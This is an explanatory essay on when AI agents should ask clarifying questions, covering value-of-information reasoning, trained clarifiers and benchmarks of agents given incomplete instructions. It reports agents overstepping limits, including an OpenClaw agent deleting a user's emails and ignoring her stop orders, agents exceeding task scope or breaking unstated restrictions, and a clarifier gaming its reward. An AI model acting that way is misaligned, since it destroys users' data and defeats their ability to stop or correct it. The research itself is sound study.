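Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 types of failure, which can overlap. In 81 incidents, users could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the system. In 60, they could see the problem but had no chance to stop the action before it took effect. In 42, someone tried to stop the system or hand the task to a person, but this did not restore human control. The researchers warn that these counts describe the public record and do not measure how often such failures happen.

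Some of the incidents ended only when people outside the conversation intervened. A man in Germany was away from home when his Amazon Alexa began playing loud music at two in the morning. He couldn't stop it from his phone, so his neighbours called the police, who entered his flat and unplugged it. A journalist repeatedly tried to steer Microsoft's Bing chatbot back to ordinary searches while it declared its love for him. Microsoft eventually fixed this by limiting the length of sessions, which users could not have done themselves.

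Even an agent that obeys every order can act too fast for anyone to stop it. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In the off-switch game, the agent has to propose an action and then wait, a pause that a stop button alone doesn't provide.

In February 2026, an AI agent lost an instruction to wait, and its user's orders to stop had no effect. The user, Summer Yue, works on AI alignment at Meta and was running the agent program OpenClaw on a computer in her home. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

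Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which shortens the earlier conversation to fit the amount of text the language model can process at once. Yue says her instruction disappeared during compaction. The agent began deleting emails and continued when she told it from her phone to stop. She had to run to the computer and end the program's processes by hand. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while Wang and colleagues put the permanent loss at more than 200 emails.

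The lost instruction could explain why the agent started deleting without approval, but not why it kept going, because Yue sent her orders to stop after the deletions had begun. The program may not have passed her messages to the model until it had finished a batch of deletions, or the model may have received them and kept deleting. The published accounts don't establish which happened. Yue was also unsure about part of the cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find and thought she might have missed something.

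When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it said yes and admitted breaking it. This is weak evidence that the rule was available during the deletions, because her question had just repeated it. The agent also said it had saved the rule in a memory file. That might protect the rule from another compaction, but the model could still fail to follow it. If the program had blocked all deletions until Yue approved a list, she would not have lost any emails, even with the instruction lost.

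## When is a question worth asking, and which question?

If a program blocks every deletion until someone approves it, the user has to approve deleting temporary files as well as contracts. To ask more selectively, an agent has to compare how well it expects to do with an answer and without one.

### The value of an answer

Decision theorists call this difference the value of information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966), and *Value of Information* (2026) applies it to agents that must choose between asking a question and getting on with the task. The calculation uses utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for the person. The value of a question is the expected utility with the answer, minus the expected utility without it, minus the cost of asking:

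Value of asking = E[max EU(a | y)] − max EU(a) − c

Here EU(a) is the expected utility of action a given what the agent believes now, EU(a | y) is its expected utility after the answer y, and c is the utility lost by asking the question. Each "max" is the value for the best action, and E is the average over the answers the agent might receive.

Suppose the assistant has not yet asked whether it may delete the old videos on the shared drive. It assigns probability p to the administrator permitting this. Deleting the videos is worth 10 if she permits it and −100 if she doesn't. Leaving them alone is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 1.

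At p = 0.8, deleting the videos without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so without an answer the assistant should leave them alone. Asking first is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, because the assistant will then delete them only after a yes.

| Probability that she permits it | Delete without asking | Leave alone | Ask first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −94.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Leave alone |
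| 0.5 | −45 | 0 | 4 | Ask |
| 0.8 | −12 | 0 | 7 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 0 | 8.5 | Ask |
| 0.995 | 9.45 | 0 | 8.95 | Delete |

Asking is better than leaving the videos alone when 10p is more than 1, so p must be above 0.1. It is better than deleting them at once when the expected harm that asking prevents, 100(1 − p), is more than 1, so p must be below 0.99. Between those limits, the assistant should ask.

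The range of p in which asking is best depends on the penalties for a wrong deletion and for asking. If someone keeps a copy of the videos elsewhere, so that the penalty for a wrong deletion is only 2, asking is best only for p between 0.1 and 0.5. At p = 0.8, the assistant should delete the videos without asking. If the penalty for a wrong deletion is still 100 but the administrator is busy, so that the penalty for asking is 5, asking is best for p between 0.5 and 0.95. If the penalty for asking rises above about 9.1, asking is never worthwhile.

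The assistant needs these numbers before it can decide whether to ask, and they can be as wrong as the numbers in a reward function. If it believes a wrong deletion loses 3 when it really loses 100, it will delete the videos at p = 0.8 without asking. Overconfidence has the same effect, as it did in the off-switch game. An assistant that puts p at 0.995 when the true figure is 0.8 will delete the videos and lose 12 on average. In both cases it never finds out what the administrator wants, because it calculates that her answer is worth less than the trouble of asking.

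### Which question?

When there are several possible questions, the agent can work out the value of each and ask the one with the highest. A common substitute is information gain, the amount by which the agent expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as the agent becomes surer of the answer.

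The question that yields the most information may not be the most valuable one. An answer about the videos removes 1 bit of uncertainty at p = 0.5 but only 0.44 bits at p = 0.91. Before any deduction for asking, however, the answer is worth 5 at p = 0.5 and 9 at p = 0.91. It is worth more at p = 0.91 because deleting the videos and leaving them alone have almost the same expected value there.

An answer can also tell the agent something new without being useful. The assistant may not know whether the administrator wants the caches cleared in alphabetical order, but the order doesn't affect the result. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states more generally that the information in an answer has no positive value if it doesn't change the agent's beliefs, what the agent has authority to do, or the value of its later actions. Authority belongs on this list because an assistant may be certain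 that the administrator would approve and still need her permission.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes REVOIR, a system that uses a language model to estimate the quantities in the formula. The model proposes five things the user might want and scores how likely each is. It then writes five candidate questions and predicts the replies. REVOIR asks a question only if the value of asking, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds the value of acting immediately. The researchers compared it with a version that chooses questions by information gain instead.

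### Asking without probabilities

Sometimes an agent has no sensible estimate of p. It can then use minimax regret, as the robot in an earlier section did to choose between questions about carpets and doors. Regret is the difference between what an action achieves and what the best action would have achieved. If the assistant deletes the videos and the administrator objects, its regret is 100. If it leaves them alone and she would have agreed to the deletion, its regret is 10. Without asking, it should leave them alone, which limits its regret to 10. Asking limits its regret to 1, the penalty for the question.

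An assistant that follows this rule doesn't have to guess p, the probability of a yes, but it will ask however low p is, even at 0.05, where the expected value of asking is negative.

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply the rule to tasks with many steps. Their agent knows how its actions affect the world but knows only an upper and a lower bound for each reward. Write f for the (discounted) number of times a policy is expected to take each action in each state, and r for the rewards, so that the policy's expected return is the sum of their products, r·f. Then

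- the regret of f under r is R(f, r) = max over g of (r·g − r·f), where g is any other policy;
- the maximum regret of f is MR(f) = max over r of R(f, r), where r is any reward function that fits the answers so far;
- the minimax regret is the smallest value of MR(f) that any policy can achieve.

The agent chooses its policy as if an opponent will then pick the reward function that maximizes that policy's regret. If the policy's maximum regret is 3, no other policy can beat it by more than 3, whatever the true rewards are.

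The agent reduces its regret by asking questions such as "Is the reward for this action in this state at least 40?" It sets the number halfway between its lower and upper bounds on that reward, so either answer halves the range. Few people can put exact numbers on their preferences, but the agent can turn such a question into a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble.

Regan and Boutilier compared two strategies for choosing which reward to ask about next. The first selects the reward with the widest range. The second, which they call the current solution strategy, ranks rewards by the width of the range multiplied by how often the agent's policy or the opponent's policy takes the rewarded action. Suppose one reward has a range of 100 for an action the policies take only 0.1 times on average, and another has a range of 20 for an action they take three times. The widest-range strategy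 selects the first reward, while the current solution strategy scores them 10 and 60 and selects the second.

They tested both on 20 randomly generated problems, each with ten states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. With the current solution strategy, the agent found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and a provably optimal one after fewer than 100 on average. It never asked about most of the rewards, but asked up to eight questions about a few important ones. At the end, 68% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. The widest-range strategy left only 16% but reduced regret more slowly, because many of its questions were irrelevant to what the agent should do.

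The saving was greater in a more structured problem, which involved dividing computing resources between two servers and had 900 combinations of state and action. Regret was close to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the combinations.

These results show that an agent can act well without knowing most of a person's reward function. They are weaker evidence of how pleasant the process would be, because a program answered every question without a mistake, and 50 questions is a lot for a problem with ten states. The questions are also much narrower than those people ask each other. An agent that asks only about single rewards would need many questions to find out what "Is anything on this drive off limits?" could settle in one exchange. Calculating the exact minimax regret was practical only for small problems, although a faster approximation came close.

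### When to stop asking

An agent that uses the value of information stops asking when no remaining question would improve its decisions enough to justify asking it, while one that uses minimax regret stops when its maximum regret is low enough. In the random problems, the agent had a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions but needed more to prove that the policy was near-optimal.

Agents often consider only one question at a time, which can make them stop asking too early. Suppose the videos belong to the administrator and a colleague, and the assistant needs permission from both. Each would independently agree with probability 0.5, and the payoffs are the same as before. If the assistant asks only the administrator and she says yes, there is still a 50% chance that moving the videos would be a serious mistake, so it would leave them where they are. Her answer alone wouldn't change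 what it does, so asking only her has a value of −1. But if the assistant plans to ask the colleague after a yes from the administrator, the expected value is 0.25 × 10 − 1.5 = 1, where 1.5 is the average penalty for asking. The assistant should therefore ask, but an agent that looks only one question ahead would not.

The right moment to ask also depends on the task. Once the assistant has deleted the videos, an answer about them comes too late. But if it asks everything at the start, some questions will be unnecessary. For example, it doesn't need to ask about the videos in a week when the caches alone hold 200 GB.

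An agent can sometimes find the missing information itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) compares asking a person with searching further. In its model, each search takes time, and a failed search can make the next one less likely to succeed, so repeated failures strengthen the case for asking. The agent can also do other work while it waits for a reply. For example, the assistant could clear the caches while the administrator thinks about the videos.

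### Prompting a language model to ask

The simplest way to make a language-model agent ask questions is to have it report how unclear the request is. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, argues that a single confidence score is not enough for this. An agent may be unsure because the task is difficult or because the user left something out, and asking the user mainly helps with the second problem.

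His prompt therefore asks for two numbers at every step. Action confidence, c, is the agent's confidence that its next action will make progress. Request uncertainty, u, is 0 if the request is complete, 0.5 if the agent would have to guess at least one preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. The rule is

if u ≥ 0.5, ask for clarification; otherwise, act.

Matsnev tested the prompt on online shopping and simulated household tasks, after removing details from half of the requests, so that a household agent might be told to "put a mug somewhere". He used an F1 score to measure how well the agents distinguished incomplete requests from complete ones. The score combines the share of an agent's questions that were necessary with the share of incomplete requests it asked about. Averaged over five language models, F1 on the household tasks was 73% higher with this prompt than with one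 that asked for a single confidence score, and 36% higher than with a version that also let the agent see its earlier scores.

The improvement looks smaller beside an agent that asks about every request. Such an agent would score about 0.67 on these tests, because half of its questions would be necessary and it would miss no incomplete request. The new prompt averaged 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.46 on shopping. It was more selective on the household tasks, where it classified 68% of requests correctly, but on shopping it classified only 49% correctly, no better than chance. The benchmark also supplied the full request whenever an agent asked, so it did not test what the agent asked.

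The extra instructions seem to have distracted the agents. Average success across all benchmarks fell from 28.6% with the single score to 27.0% with the two numbers. Matsnev found that agents sometimes wrote at length about whether a request was complete and then reasoned little about the next action. The models were also overconfident about their actions, whichever prompt they were given.

A fixed threshold doesn't adjust for the stakes. If u were the probability of guessing wrong, a threshold of 0.5 would suit mistakes twice as bad as asking a question. For the videos, where a mistake is 100 times as bad as asking, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 1%.

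### Rewarding a model for its questions

Researchers can also train an agent to ask questions, and several methods do this with a hand-designed reward function. In *Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) trained a program to answer questions about films, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They subtracted between 0 and 2 if the program had asked the teacher for help, to represent the teacher's patience. With a deduction of 0.5, asking is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 25 percentage points. As the deduction grew, the programs asked less, and those that already had the knowledge they needed stopped asking first.

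In *DialFRED*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022) penalized a simulated household robot for each question it asked. The part of the robot that chose the questions received 1 for a completed task and lost 0.01 for each step, 0.05 for each question and 0.1 for each question the simulated user couldn't answer. A valid question was worth asking if it raised the chance of success by more than five percentage points or saved more than five steps. In rooms it had not seen before, the robot completed 18.3% of tasks without questions and 33.6% with an average of 0.71 questions per task. It completed 32.0% when the researchers gave it the answers to every relevant question at the start, an average of 3.24 per task, so a few well-chosen questions were at least as useful as all of them.

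Rewarding an agent for success and giving it a penalty for each question provides little guidance on how to phrase its questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) illustrates the problem with a user who asks about a company's "operating loss carryforward" when the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. A language model guided only by a prompt asked for more context, and when the user repeated the question, it gave a wrong answer. A model trained with the paper's method, CIGAsk, asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019 and answered correctly.

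CIGAsk rewards the final answer and adds two further rewards. The first scores how useful each question was:

IG = log P(correct answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

The probabilities come from a copy of the model that doesn't change during training. If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6, IG is log 3, or about 1.1. Training multiplies this by 0.3, so the reward for the question is 0.33. If the reply only repeats the original question, the reward is almost zero.

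The other reward concerns the decision to ask:

| | Ambiguous query | Clear query |
|---|---|---|
| The model asks | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| The model doesn't ask | −0.3 | 0 |

By this table alone, if a model assigns probability q to a query being ambiguous, its expected reward is 0.6q − 0.3 for asking and −0.3q for not asking, so asking is better when q is above one third. The threshold would have been one half if the designers had also rewarded the model with 0.3 for not asking about a clear query. The table therefore favours asking in doubtful cases.

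The main test was PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. The score below runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the model's wording matches the correct answer.

| Training | Answer score | Asks about ambiguous queries | Asks about clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the answer only | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| Answer and usefulness of questions | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
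| Answer and decision to ask | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| All three rewards | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

The reward for the decision made the model ask much more often, and the reward for usefulness improved its answers after asking. The model trained only by imitation never asked anything. Compared with that model, the same method raised the score from 0.638 to 0.724 on AbgCoQA, which consists of conversations about a text. On AmbigNQ, a set of general-knowledge questions, it raised the share of exactly correct answers from 11% to 51%.

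Only 16% of PACIFIC's queries are ambiguous, so with the 26% in the last row, a model would direct about three in five of its questions at queries that were already clear. Li, Wu and Meng ran each training setup only once, on small models. GPT-4o simulated the user, whose intent was always fully specified. The method also needs someone to label each training query as ambiguous or clear.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use a similar reward for agents that operate software tools. They leave the agent itself unchanged and train a small second model, the clarifier, to decide after each tool call whether to ask the user something. Its reward is the change in the average log-probability of each token of the user's true goal, G:

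R = (1/L) log P(G | conversation, question, reply) − (1/L) log P(G | conversation)

L is the number of tokens in G. The reward is zero if the clarifier asks nothing, which makes silence the better choice when a question would only add noise. The true goal is available only during training, so afterwards the clarifier has to recognise useful questions without it.

They tested the clarifier on τ-Bench, a customer service simulation with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Averaged over five agents, the success rate rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task. A larger clarifier without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and success fell slightly, to 23.0%. Replacing information gain with another model's rating of each question gave poor results on the airline tasks, which suggests that a well-phrased question is not necessarily useful.

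Most of the remaining failures had little to do with missing information. One agent completed 15.4% of the tasks without questions and 17.8% with the trained clarifier. When the researchers gave it the user's full intentions at the start, it still completed only 18%, so the clarifier had recovered nearly all the benefit of knowing what the user wanted.

An agent can game a reward for asking questions, just as it can game any other reward. Deng and colleagues warn that the clarifier can earn a high reward without learning to ask anything specific if the simulated user reveals the goal in reply to a vague question. They used a stricter simulated user that gave information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. With CIGAsk, the choice of model to calculate the reward mattered a lot. When the model in training scored its own questions, its answer score on PACIFIC fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

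### What too many questions cost people

The penalty for asking a question can greatly change an agent's behaviour. Gao and colleagues also trained their robot with a penalty of 0.002 per question instead of 0.05, a smaller penalty for invalid questions, and a chance to ask after every step. It asked 21.39 questions per task, but success in unfamiliar rooms rose only from 33.6% to 34.7%. That is nearly 1,900 extra questions for each additional success. The simulated user had unlimited patience, whereas people who taught the cooking program VAL found an average of 45 confirmations tedious.

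More questions don't always help the agent. When Deng and colleagues raised the number of questions their clarifier could ask, the success rate rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. They think the extra exchanges distracted the agent.

A fixed penalty per question is also a crude measure of the burden on the person answering, because it treats a yes-or-no question like a request for three paragraphs of explanation. REVOIR bases the penalty on length instead. Its own messages carry no penalty up to 100 words, and the user's carry none up to 50. Beyond that, the penalty rises until it reaches 1 at twice the limit. Timing also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites research from 2004 in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did their tasks, and a 2008 study of the burden of recovering from a badly timed one.

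Asking is even more of a burden when one person supervises many agents, because a question from one delays her answers to the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* treats her attention as a resource that the tasks share, so an agent that searches for an answer itself leaves her more time for the other tasks. If twenty agents each ask three questions an hour and every answer takes two minutes, she needs two hours to answer each hour's questions.

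She may then start approving requests without reading them. If she does, the assistant's question about the videos will always get a yes, and the assistant will delete them. At p = 0.8, that is worth −12, and asking lowers it to −13. The assistant would do better to leave the videos alone without asking.

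## What do agents do when an instruction leaves something out?

An agent has to notice that something is missing before it can decide whether a question is worth asking. An instruction about the shared drive could leave out part of the goal, a limit on how to reach it, or when to stop.

| What is missing | What the administrator says | What the assistant still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the goal | "Make some room on the drive" | How much room she needs |
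| A limit on means | "Free 200 GB" | Whether the backups are off limits |
| The point at which to stop | "Start deleting the old videos" | How many to delete |

An assistant told to "make some room" has an obvious reason to ask how much, but "free 200 GB" sounds complete, so the assistant may never suspect that there is a rule about backups.

When an agent does notice a gap, it can guess, ask, refuse, or choose an action that is acceptable under every reading of the instruction. Suppose the administrator says, "Delete the old videos," and the 90 GB of videos consist of 60 GB of outdated training recordings and 30 GB of films from past office parties. "Old" could mean outdated or simply made long ago. The training recordings are old in both senses, so the assistant can delete them now and ask about the party films. In general, if A(r) is the set of actions the instructor would accept under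 reading r, the safe actions are those that belong to every set:

A(r₁) ∩ A(r₂) ∩ … ∩ A(rₙ)

This protects the instructor only if the agent has considered the reading she intended. Sometimes the sets share no useful action, and the agent still has to guess, ask or refuse.

### How much do missing details matter?

Researchers can measure the effect of a gap by taking a task that agents can already do and removing information from the instruction. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, did this with long tasks from three existing benchmarks, which cover the use of online tools, office work in a simulated company, and software repair. A language model split each instruction into pieces of information and gave each piece two scores from 0 to 1. Criticality is high if the task would fail without the piece, and guessability is high if an agent could infer it. The pieces most worth removing have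 the highest

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

An essential file name that nobody could guess has a priority of 1, while one the agent could easily infer has a priority of 0. The researchers deleted one or two pieces from each instruction and kept 285 incomplete versions.

Five models then attempted each version three times, with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The simulated user was another language model that had access to the deleted details and answered only questions about them. The table gives the results for 100 tasks with online tools. A task counts as a success if at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

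| Model | Full instruction | Incomplete, can't ask | Incomplete, can ask | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Letting agents ask questions recovered between 43% and 67% of the success lost when pieces of the instruction were deleted. (Elsewhere in the paper, Gemini 3 Pro's score with questions is 77%.) Asking helped most when more was missing. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 61% to 74% with one piece deleted, and from 39% to 81% with two.

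In software repair, some of the same models rarely or never asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts and its success stayed at 79%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. But GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rose from 69% to 91%. On the office tasks, the chance to ask raised success by only 4 to 7 percentage points, even though GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts.

Models could fill some gaps without help. When a tool-use instruction lacked background knowledge, such as the meaning of a jargon term, they succeeded on 75% to 92% of tasks without asking, though there were probably only about a dozen such tasks, judging by the percentages. When the instruction didn't identify the file or database to use, they succeeded on 35% to 49%.

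These results don't show how much an ordinary omission matters, since half of the tool-use versions were included in the benchmark because agents always failed without the missing detail. On the other hand, counting the best of three attempts overstates how well agents would do in practice, since the administrator can't let an assistant delete three different sets of files and keep the best result.

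Agents also asked fewer questions when told that the user was busy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when its prompt described a user waiting to answer, and 124 when the prompt described a busy executive. Asking raised the share of each task's requirements that the agent met by 25.6 percentage points with the waiting user and by 16.7 points with the executive.

### A missing goal and a missing limit

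An agent may finish a task and still break a rule that its instructor forgot to mention, so *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored completion separately from compliance with the task's restrictions. The researchers adapted 48 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and setting folder permissions, and gave each one a complete instruction and six incomplete versions, in which the goal, the context or the restrictions were either ambiguous or missing. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the versions and the researchers reviewed them. For a task that involved counting the lines in a file, the version with an ambiguous goal asked for a "suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal named the file without saying what to do with it.

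The researchers tested two DeepSeek V4 models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. They ran each model in four harnesses, the programs that give a model tools and control what information it sees. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how the agents would have done with answers. For every run in which an agent asked a question, they replaced the result with the average that the same model and harness achieved on the complete instruction.

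| Instruction | Completed | Complied with restrictions | Did both | Asked | Did both, estimated with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
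| Ambiguous restrictions | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Missing restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

When the instruction left out the goal, agents usually didn't finish the task but kept to the restrictions. Some were right not to finish, because they had asked what to do and were waiting for a reply. When the instruction left out the restrictions, agents completed as many tasks as they did with full instructions but broke the restrictions in 95% of runs. They asked questions in only 5% of those runs, so answers could have done little to improve the result.

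The zero for missing restrictions partly reflects the test's design. In the scheduling task, the complete instruction forbids the agent from opening certain private documents, and the tool descriptions include warnings that these documents contain credentials and aren't needed. The version with missing restrictions removes the ban and the warnings, and adds a suggestion to use any validation material that seems useful. A conscientious new employee might open the documents too. The result shows only that agents don't discover a rule when most of the clues to it are removed, and they might still follow a more obvious rule.

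Huang and colleagues found that missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did. Pu and colleagues observed that vague wording such as "the file" often led to confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the information completely might prompt a question, which seems to point the other way. The estimates in the table help to reconcile the two findings. Success is lower with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one if the agent gets no answer (12.5% against 25.0%), but higher if it does (36.6% against 31.6%), because agents ask about a missing goal more often. These estimates are optimistic because they are based on the assumption that each answer supplies everything the agent needs, and they leave out any restriction the agent broke before asking.

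How often agents asked depended heavily on the harness. Averaged over the incomplete instructions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Success with complete instructions was a poor predictor of success with incomplete ones. Of the five models, the two GPT-5.6 models did best with complete instructions and worst with incomplete ones. Estimates that gave models credit for asking produced the same ranking for incomplete instructions.

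### Guessing which object the user means

A wrong guess does the most damage when the agent can't undo its action. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied operations work, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. They based 69 kinds of task on documented incidents, software vulnerabilities and the behaviour of real tools, and wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each, 2,208 in all. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action (four levels), how precisely they identified the object (four levels), and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared system. The correct action was the same in every version of a task. The agents could run commands without approval, and a run counted as safe only if the agent changed the right object and nothing else.

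| Agent software and model | Safe success | Wrong object or too broad an action | Asked | Refused | Stopped at analysis or a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 2.5% | 25.7% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 0.2% | 18.6% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 2.2% | 10.4% |
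| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 0.0% | 7.0% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because some runs ended without an informative message. In every row, the agent overstepped more often than it succeeded safely. Agents crossed a boundary in 27% to 46% of all runs. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 55.8% to 67.8%, because it counts only the runs in which the agent acted.

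Most of the wrong guesses concerned the object. When the instruction named it exactly, 68% of the agents' actions were safe, compared with only 9% at the vaguest level, where several objects fitted the description. Agents did ask questions more often as the object became less clear, probably because they could see the candidates and ask which one the user meant.

The danger of a mistake hardly affected the agents' behaviour. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the effects would stay contained and in 64.0% when a mistake would spread and be impossible to undo. An agent that weighed the value of an answer against the trouble of asking would have asked much more often when a mistake was irreversible. However, the instructions conveyed the danger only through their wording, and two of the three models were small, so stronger models may respond to it better.

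Ji and colleagues counted a question as a decision not to act and didn't measure how much an answer would have helped. They found that the program a model runs in could make it ask fewer questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex program as in OpenCode, where it tended to stop after making a plan or doing a trial run. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking a more obvious option.

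### When there may be nothing left to do

None of these three studies tests a missing stopping condition separately. Pu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues treat the criteria for being finished as part of the goal. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) examines one case of a missing stopping condition, in which the user asks for a repair that someone has already made. The agents had trouble recognising that the code was correct and tended to edit it anyway.

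Telling agents to either fix the code or leave it alone reduced these needless edits, but it also made them leave incomplete repairs alone. In those cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an edit only 18.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 mini only 6.4%. The instruction didn't give the agents a reliable way to tell whether the work was finished.

### One sentence about scope

In October 2026, the Romanian technology site Playtech reported that removing one sentence from the instructions made Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, exceed its task in 17.1% of tests, up from none (*O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*). The figure comes from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, May 2026).

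The article describes the sentence as a requirement to get the user's consent before doing more. Qu calls it a consent declaration and treats it as text that spells out the authorised scope. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, also describes it as an explicit statement of scope. If the sentence did state the scope, the agent lost a description of what it was allowed to do as well as an order to ask questions.

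The comparison used pairs of scenarios that differed only in this declaration. Qu reports p = 0.00024, which the exact test gives if 13 scenarios changed, all in the same direction. Since 13 is 17.1% of 76, the main result probably comes from about 76 pairs. The whole study covered 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Removing the declaration raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on every model that Qu compared this way.

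Qu concludes that when a test spells out the scope, agents match their behaviour to that text and stop working out the boundaries for themselves. Such a test therefore can't show how an agent behaves when the user forgets to state the scope. But users want agents to follow stated limits, and Claude Code stayed within the task in 83% of the scenarios even when no limit was stated. A sentence about scope is therefore well worth writing, although agents sometimes break limits that users have set.

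The software around the model also affected how often agents went beyond the task. According to Playtech, they did so in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini's command-line tool, but in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in OpenHands, which asks for permission to continue.

Researchers also have to decide when filling a gap counts as going too far. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) treats an extra action more leniently if the agent asked first, if the instruction plausibly covered it, or if the agent chose the most natural reading of an unclear request. For example, "Clean it up" covers tidying the file the agent was already editing. An agent can also excuse an extra change by disclosing it and explaining how to undo it, but only if the change is reversible.

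### What users complain about

Researchers created the gaps in these experiments on purpose. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong in ordinary use. They collected 163,487 posts published between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about coding tools, AI agents and language models. They identified 23 kinds of failure, first by reading posts themselves and then by using GPT-5.1 to look for kinds they had missed. They excluded cases where the agent wasn't capable of the task.

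GPT-5.1 then labelled the full collection and found 6,623 descriptions of failures in 4,367 posts. In a check against human labels on 95 posts, about 95% of its reports were correct, but it missed about a third of the failures people had identified.

| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Stopped before the task was done | 4.5% |
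| Took a consequential action without asking | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

Complaints about agents that should have asked a question outnumbered complaints about needless questions by more than three to one. However, people chose which failures to write about, and they are more likely to write about a deleted database than an unnecessary question, so the ratio doesn't show how often agents make either mistake.

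Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom judged five kinds of failure. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many of these users had experienced it. The users rated needless questions as one of the least serious failures, at 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. They generally expected the more serious failures, including consequential actions taken without asking, to be harder to notice. So if an agent guesses wrong about something important, its user may not find out in time to correct it.

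Some agent programs try to prevent this by asking permission before they run certain commands. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may have been unnecessary, or people may have stopped reading them. Unlike a clarifying question, a permission request can appear when the agent knows exactly what the user wants, and it may not appear when the agent has misunderstood a request that needs only ordinary commands.

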